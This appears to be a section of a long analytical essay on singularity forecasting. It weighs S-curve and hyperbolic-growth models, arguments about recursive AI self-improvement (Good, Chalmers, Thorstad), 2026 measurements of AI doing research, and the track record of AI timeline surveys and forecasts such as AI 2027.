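Theodore Modis thinks that the whole cascade will level off as well. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, argues that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. The standard equation for such a curve is

dN/dt = rN × (1 − N/M)

where r is the initial growth rate and M is the ceiling. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches M, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. Modis calculates that the "knee", where an exponential begins to look explosive, comes at no more than about 13% of the ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* he concludes that only about another tenfold growth can follow Kurzweil's knee.

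Early data cannot settle this dispute. When a quantity has reached 1% of its ceiling, the S-curve is only 1% below the exponential it started on. At 5% of the ceiling the gap is 5%, which is less than the typical error in von Foerster's population data. At half the ceiling the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve, but by then the slowdown is obvious. So a forecaster who has only the early part of the curve can fit almost any ceiling to it.

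A pause in growth can easily look like a ceiling, and Modis himself has had trouble telling them apart. As evidence of a slowdown, he wrote that the number of internet users had stopped growing, and he attributed this in the West to saturation. He added "for the time being", but internet use in the West still had further to rise.

Modis has also tested the two curves against later events. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he says that an exponential trend in major milestones predicted new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His S-curve puts the next at about 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology. He deserves credit for naming dates. However, he is deciding what counts as a milestone in a test of his own theory, and an admirer of Kurzweil could argue that the rise of deep learning in the 2010s was one.

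The claim that all growth follows S-curves is also too strong. Yakovenko emphasises that from about 3000 BCE until the twentieth century, world population grew faster than its earlier exponential trend. Growth did eventually slow, but an S-curve fitted in the year 1000 would have badly mispredicted the next thousand years. Even a correct S-curve rules out only infinite growth. If AI levels off at a million times human ability, that would still be a singularity in the ordinary sense.

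### Two economic tests with opposite results

Economists have looked for signs of an approaching singularity in the statistics. In the model Nordhaus (2015) built for *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the outcome depends mainly on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, above all labour. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation in which the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. At that elasticity, firms use about 1.25% more capital relative to labour when its relative price falls by 1%. Capital therefore takes a growing share of income, and the part of the economy that improves by 10% a year comes to make up most of the whole. Growth accelerates even though the pace of invention stays constant. With an elasticity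 below 1, labour would become a bottleneck instead.

Nordhaus derived six predictions about which way various statistics should be moving if such a singularity were coming. Four of them had the wrong direction. Productivity growth, for example, should have been speeding up but was slowing down. He concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his conclusion as not before 2100.

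This is a good test because it could have given the opposite result, and anyone can repeat it with newer data. It provides strong evidence that no economic singularity was under way in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about the 2040s, because the final version came out in 2021, before the present generation of AI, and capital's share rises only slowly in the simulation. A date of 2100 also requires extending recent trends for most of a century, a practice sceptics criticise in Kurzweil.

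Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, studied a much longer period and got a very different result. He modelled world economic output since 10,000 BCE with a version of von Foerster's equation that adds random shocks, such as an epidemic that might delay an invention by centuries. He estimated p at 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that this never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

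That last number assumes the model is right. The chance that the model is wrong is vastly greater, so the number is unsuitable as a credence. Roodman himself says that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics. The model also fits the past strangely well, with most historical observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, where only a fifth would fall if it were well calibrated. It therefore allows for larger shocks than the recorded past suggests, yet it still gives a future without an explosion almost no chance.

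As with population, we can check this forecast early by looking at the growth rate. If the world economy were following a smooth curve with Roodman's exponent that reaches infinity in 2047, it would be growing at almost 9% a year in 2026. The actual rate is about 3%. In the United States, output per person has grown steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year.

Roodman offers the model as an outside view, an estimate from the general historical record that ignores the details of the present case. He wants forecasters to weigh it against the inside view of most economists, who expect growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less. His best argument against them is that standard growth models produce steady growth only if the economist assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate. If every input depends on the others, growth speeds up or the economy shrinks. In an earlier version, Roodman added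 natural resources to the feedback and found that an explosion could lead to a collapse. He therefore interprets the model's infinity as a sign of instability in either direction.

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, uses the result in a similarly modest way. He answers people who find explosive growth too wild to consider by pointing out that growth accelerated for most of history and that the steady last two centuries may be a "blip". He does not treat Roodman's date as his main forecast, and he agrees that steady growth is a reason to doubt very early dates. This seems the right use of the model, which shows that a return to accelerating growth is worth considering but adds very little to the case for the 2040s in particular.

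### The charge of historicism

Some critics object to any attempt to derive the future from laws of history. The philosopher Karl Popper called this historicism, the belief that whoever discovers the laws of historical development can prophesy human destiny. *The same old historicism, now on AI*, an essay on a machine-learning blog, applies the criticism to Kurzweil's exponential laws. It objects to futurists presenting personal prophecies as science, not to imagining such futures.

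Popper distinguished laws of physics, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that support them. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he used population growth as his example and wrote that a trend might persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Three years later von Foerster and his colleagues published their formula, and the population growth rate peaked within the next ten years.

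One reply is that people can forecast from trends without believing in destiny. A former analyst at the research firm Gartner, commenting on the essay, said that audits had found about 82% of his team's predictions correct. They were about information security, probably over about five years, which is very different from predicting the fate of humanity. But they show that the method can work when someone checks the results and the horizon is short. Most of the criticism also doesn't apply to Roodman's use of history, because he gives probabilities and treats his result as one perspective among several.

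This objection is harder for Kurzweil to answer. He has called the singularity our "destiny", and Fisher and Severini note that he finds a purpose in the spread of order through the universe. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis accuses him of "para-science" that neglects uncertainties. But Modis's rule that all natural growth ends in an S-curve is also a law of history and needs the same kind of support.

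Popper's distinction suggests that someone who extends a trend should name the conditions that sustain it and give evidence that they will last. The old hyperbolic growth depended on more output leading to more people, and more people to more ideas. More output no longer leads to more people, so anyone who expects the acceleration to resume needs another source of ideas. The usual candidate is AI that does research.

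## The argument from self-improving machines

A forecast can rest on a mechanism, such as AI that does AI research, instead of a fitted curve. A forecaster who knows what drives a change can work out what would sustain or stop it, which the curve alone does not show.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Many people who quote the passage leave out the condition he attached to this last claim, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

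Good also answered a critic who saw no point in building a machine as clever as a person, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that at double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent, though he gave no calculation to support this.

The argument has two gaps. A machine that beats any one person at design may still not beat the thousands of people who build AI together. And even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements may shrink so quickly that they add up to very little.

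### Chalmers's three premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rewrote the argument so that a sceptic has to say which step fails. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and greater-than-human AI is more intelligent than the cleverest person. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

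1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be greater-than-human AI soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is greater-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Counting everything that could prevent superintelligence as a defeater would make the conclusion almost empty, so Chalmers did not do so.

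Chalmers's paper defines the three levels, although a critic who heard him give the argument in a talk complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that he refused to define them. The definitions assume that intelligence is a single quantity that applies to people, mice and machines alike, so Chalmers also gave a version of the argument without that assumption. It requires only some ability, perhaps programming, that makes a system proportionately better at building systems with the same ability. Programming skill would then grow explosively, and other abilities would improve only to the extent that they are correlated with it. He found such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

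### Reaching and passing the human level

Chalmers gave two arguments that human-level AI is possible. One is that the brain is a machine made of parts that obey physical laws, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

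Some critics deny that any computer program could match human thought. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replied that engineers need not restrict themselves to ordinary programs, and that an artificial system might use the same processes. Searle's objection, that a machine could behave intelligently without having a mind, does not affect the argument if we measure intelligence by behaviour. A machine that designs better machines would transform the world whether or not it understood what it was doing. A third objection is that a nonphysical mind steers the brain in ways no machine can copy. Chalmers saw little evidence for this but did not rule it out.

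The argument doesn't give a date. In 2010 Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. He thought it more likely than not that it would arrive before 2100. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, one of the company's leaders, said human-level AI was already here. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, more modestly described the model as the automated research intern he had wanted.

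To get from human-level to greater-than-human AI, developers need a method they can keep improving. Machine learning, which produces today's AI, is such a method, because developers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Having children does not qualify, because parents cannot produce more intelligent babies by taking more care. Brain simulation alone does not qualify either, because a more accurate simulation is only a more accurate copy of the brain.

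A sceptic could reply that humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the limit so recently. Genewein and colleagues discuss a newer version of the objection, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn from concepts that people have already formed and may be unable to form new ones. For example, a model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity. Genewein and colleagues add that a very large group of human-level systems might still far outperform people. AI has also solved mathematical problems that human experts had failed to solve, so a general ceiling at the human level looks unlikely, although mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answers.

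### From slightly smarter to superintelligent

The last premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations give a hundredfold gain. But if the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

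Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He considered the difference in their design ability relatively small, yet Turing helped create the computer and the average person created nothing comparable. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the thesis will hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little direct support.

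### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Thorstad accepts human-level AI for the sake of argument but disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and most proponents expect faster growth than that.

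Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to what engineers can measure. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of oil reservoirs. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

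This evidence is weaker than it seems, because whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as much. Steady growth in the rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already conceded that rescaling intelligence can make an explosion appear or disappear. A more useful measure for this argument is how much research an AI system can do in a month.

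Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. For computing, he relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that Moore's law survived only because companies put in far more labour and money. Thorstad expects AI researchers to have the same trouble, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

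A single bottleneck can also hold up the whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a job instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the job gets only ten times faster. Better chips require mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can suddenly build those thousands of times faster. Under a summary of the paper that Harris posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that developers can often work around a shortage. If they run out of data, they can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. That is a good answer for data, but such workarounds do little to speed up the building of factories.

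Finally, growth has physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them into a chip makes the chip harder to cool. Chalmers agreed that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or other resources. But he saw no reason to think that the human brain is close to what physics allows, so the limit on intelligence could be far above the human level.

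Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is particularly strong. Bostrom modelled the speed of AI progress as design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. In one version, the difficulty falls as the system improves, so its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom justified the falling difficulty by supposing that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. But figures from Bloom and co-authors show that the effort was rising steeply, so the difficulty was rising too.

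### Why returns to research decide the matter

Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, and that they get twice as much done each month whenever their ability doubles. Each doubling also needs more research than the last, because the problems get harder. If the next doubling needs 1.6 times as much research, it takes 1.6/2 = 0.8 times as long as the last one, and if it needs 2.2 times as much, it takes 1.1 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

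| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Five doublings | Ten doublings | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long | 40 months | 54 months | 60 months |
| Equally long | 60 months | 120 months | Never |
| 1.1 times as long | 73 months | 191 months | Never |

Research gets harder in every row, but in the top row the researchers improve faster than the difficulty grows. Diminishing returns therefore do not rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on whether each doubling needs more or less than twice the research of the one before. Another reader of Harris's summary made a similar point, using economic models in which growth accelerates even though ideas get harder to find. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, and that believers in an explosion still have to show that researchers would improve fast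 enough to offset them. Yudkowsky, who has written at length about what he calls "cognitive reinvestment", describes this as an open problem.

Bloom and co-authors' figure is less discouraging for believers than it first appears. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, so it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over that time, so each doubling needed about 14% more research than the one before, far below the 100% that would prevent an explosion. If AI researchers ran on those chips, and twice the computing power meant twice the research, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last.

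The argument's weak point is the assumption that doubling computing power doubles research. By Bloom and co-authors' numbers, an explosion requires each doubling of computing power to produce at least 14% more research. Genewein and colleagues argue that more computing power lets a developer run more copies of an artificial researcher. The developer could have twenty times as many copies within hours by diverting computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. The semiconductor industry took four decades to increase its number of researchers by a similar factor.

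But they accept that this speeds up only the thinking. Artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments, and factories would still have to make new chips. In the top row of the table, the twentieth doubling takes about five days, which is too short to design, build and test a new generation of hardware, so real progress would have to fall behind the formula before then. Chips are also only one part of AI progress, and there is no comparable forty-year record for the algorithms behind today's models.

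### AI doing AI research in 2026

The calculation assumes that AI does all the research. Researchers have recently begun to test how close it is to that.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. Each model worked on eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. The model chose the experiments and the same coding agent always ran them, so the model's own programming skill did not affect the result. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt at each problem from a group of 24 human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its real advantage could be small or very large.

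This result bears directly on the bottleneck argument. If researchers have to wait for experiments, choosing better ones gets more out of the same machines. The trend is harder to interpret because it depends on the measure. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But when Sherburn compared the models' final scores, they doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The models are quickly becoming more efficient at reaching a given result, while the quality of their best results is improving at the old pace.

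TasteVal gives the model a problem to solve, but researchers also have to choose their problems. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to propose better questions. Political science is very different from AI research, so this is only weak evidence about AI laboratories.

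The research group Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer versions of those two. None met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. According to Hong and colleagues, one reason for the gap between benchmark results and performance on real work is that ordinary benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade.

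Grading could also be a serious obstacle, because a system that improves itself has to recognise which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it might stall the whole process. Even people find it hard to judge research. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which proposal in each pair is better, and estimated that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. Developers therefore have no simple score for good research judgement that they could train a model to maximise.

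These tests show that AI can already do some parts of AI research better and more cheaply than experts, but not that the feedback loop has closed. Rising spending on hardware would improve the models even if AI contributed nothing to its own development. A better test would compare how fast a laboratory progresses with and without AI systems doing research, using the same computing power.

### What the mechanism supports

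If AI takes over all of AI research, including choosing problems and judging results, and if each doubling of ability needs less than twice the research of the one before, then progress will accelerate until it meets a bottleneck or a physical limit. Chalmers thought that if anything prevented this, it would most likely be a decision by people or machines not to build the next system. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

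The mechanism allows a very wide range of speeds. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, the process ends after five years. With a factor of 0.9 it ends after ten years, with 0.95 after twenty, and with 0.99 after a hundred. Nobody has measured the factor for AI research nearly well enough to tell these apart, or to be sure that it is below 1. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI progress might continue to accelerate over the next few years, but that self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly.

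To predict a date, a forecaster also has to estimate when AI will take over the research. According to Chalmers, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky relied on hardware trends for his date and later marked his article as obsolete. These failures count against their estimates of when AI would be good enough to start the process, but they are little evidence about what would happen after it started.

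## How AI forecasts have turned out

Good and Yudkowsky were not the only ones to predict dates that proved too early. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would pass for human about 30% of the time in a short conversation. Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs, said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, expected the problem of creating AI to be largely solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, though he later disputed the quotation.

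These predictions missed by decades. But people remember the most embarrassing failures, so a few famous examples are a poor guide to how accurate AI forecasts usually are.

### The collection of 2012

Armstrong and Sotala used a more systematic collection. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. He left dates for AI somewhat below or above human level unchanged, since there were about as many of each.

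Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, amateurs and other non-experts. A common explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too distant for anyone to refute it during the predictor's career. The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, and most experts chose dates outside that range. There is less support for a rival theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Among 55 predictors whose life expectancy Armstrong and Sotala could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

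The experts also disagreed, often by fifty years. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and the number of years they had looked ahead followed much the same pattern as in the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer predictions might well contain the same errors. That is a fair warning, but fifteen cases are few, and the similarity shows only that people kept looking ahead by the same number of years. Someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI was twenty years away could still be right.

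There are good reasons to expect experts to be bad at predicting when AI will arrive. Research on expertise finds that people become good judges when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI's arrival does it rarely and may wait decades for the answer. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is work of a known kind, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, even for something as creative as a video game, but nobody could estimate when a mathematician would have the idea needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when Armstrong and Sotala wrote. Many people predicted when AI would arrive by asking when computers would match the brain's power. That method makes sense only if no new insights are needed, an assumption few of them argued for.

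### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for others to score. In a 1999 book, he described the years 2009 and 2019 in detail. He later graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions, and they judged about half right and half wrong. Armstrong considered this good for a ten-year forecast. In his second assessment, published in 2020, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements about 2019 and rated more than half false.

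The gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' shows how much the score of a loosely worded prediction depends on who grades it. The drop in accuracy from ten-year to twenty-year predictions matters more for judging his singularity date of 2045, which he first published forty years in advance.

### What AI researchers expect

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence), and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply (full automation of labour). To combine the answers, they fitted a curve to each person's probabilities and averaged the curves. The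 average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

The instructions for both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the time businesses need to adopt the machines, which Sarma and colleagues gave as one reason for this gap, should not have affected the answers. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task in a plumber's working day better and more cheaply than the plumber, they can do the plumber's job. Anyone who gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task this well by 2047 should therefore give at least a 50% chance that they will be able to do every occupation by the same year.

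Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. This may have brought hard cases to mind. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect on the answers. Some respondents named the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, while others gave the chance that it would happen within a stated number of years.

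| Question in 2023 | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| All tasks, respondent names the years | 17 |
| All tasks, respondent gives the probabilities | 34 |
| All tasks, both versions combined | 24 |
| Projection from past progress in the respondent's own field | 19 |
| All occupations | 93 |

Most respondents probably worked out a date only when they read the question. The year 2047 is therefore a poor basis for planning, but the survey still shows that few AI researchers rule out human-level AI within their lifetimes.

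Changes between surveys are more informative, because Grace and colleagues repeated the same questions. The date for all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 24, so researchers did not always think AI was the same distance away. An older poll, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had put even odds at about 2040 to 2050, so surveyed experts have named dates around the middle of the century for more than a decade. The date for all occupations is less stable, moving from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116.

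Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 specific tasks. Respondents expected all but six to be feasible within ten years. The six included producing publishable mathematical theorems, which AI systems were already doing by 2026.

The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of leading to an extremely good outcome for humanity and a 5% chance of leading to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents. But nearly half of these optimists still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and more than half of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. Other versions of the question mentioned extinction or permanent loss of power more directly, and their medians were 5% or 10%, so wording mattered much less here than it did for dates. Nobody can yet check these answers against what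 happens, and agreement between them does not make them accurate.

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran another wave in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a more recent forecast from a separate panel, with a median of 2050 for the year when most panel members will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition covers only non-physical work, so it is easier to meet than "every task", but most of the panel must also recognise that it has been met.

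### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute has also compared forecasters' views of the distant future with their accuracy on nearer questions. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. They could earn money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. The participants included experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers, as well as superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions.

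By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
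| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the maths olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid progress in language models led to all four results, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. The participants greatly overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000.

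Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat trend extrapolation. These results support extending a trend for two or three years, but give little support to extending one for decades, as von Foerster's population curve did.

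The same people made forecasts for 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Months of argument changed few minds, and the two groups differed most about AI. Grace and colleagues quote the median estimates for extinction caused by AI as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

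These numbers may reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones most interested in such risks. In a related poll, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. In a comment on the announcement, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts had thought about the risks before. That is plausible, but the poll did not test it.

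### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through its newsletter or social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better than humans by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

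| | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
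| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The accuracy of the FrontierMath and SWE-Bench forecasts is less impressive than it looks, because many participants had less progress left to predict. Several weeks after opening the survey, the organisers updated the starting scores to those of OpenAI's o3 model, which had reached 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-Bench.

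They were worse at forecasting effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost double what they expected, even though they had unusually high expectations of AI. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that AI could help people make biological or similar weapons, and it did. But they greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about technology.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. One reason is that the two groups can agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks human-level AI is decades away partly because he considers benchmarks a weak guide to it, so a high score on FrontierMath gives him little reason to change his mind.

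### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI fully automates programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. It includes many numerical predictions for specific dates, so the group can compare them with what happens.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each quantity has changed with how fast it changed in the scenario. A score of 1 means the two rates are equal, and 0.5 means the real change is half as fast. The paper averages the scores within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then across categories. In February 2026, the result was about 65% of the scenario's pace.

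They then stretched the rest of the scenario to match. The takeoff originally started at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029 instead of late 2027. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they pushed these dates back by up to another year.

The scores for AI 2027's individual predictions varied a lot. AI 2027 predicted that the best result on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also gave one company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

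The forecasters graded their own predictions, and their choices affected the result. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75%, but the forecasters chose a lower figure of about 65% because they did not want computing power to dominate. A graph published with the scenario also contained an error. AI's progress on long programming tasks was at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but 104% of the pace in the model that the graph was meant to show.

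In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as its working figure. The update removed some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been especially slow, so the ten-point rise does not show that progress had caught up with the predictions by that much. It also reported clear misses. China had not merged its AI companies' work into a national effort, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had barely moved.

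### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland's own forecasts changed much more than the grades did. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which each gave a 50% chance to AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved both dates about a year and a half earlier.

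| Time of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

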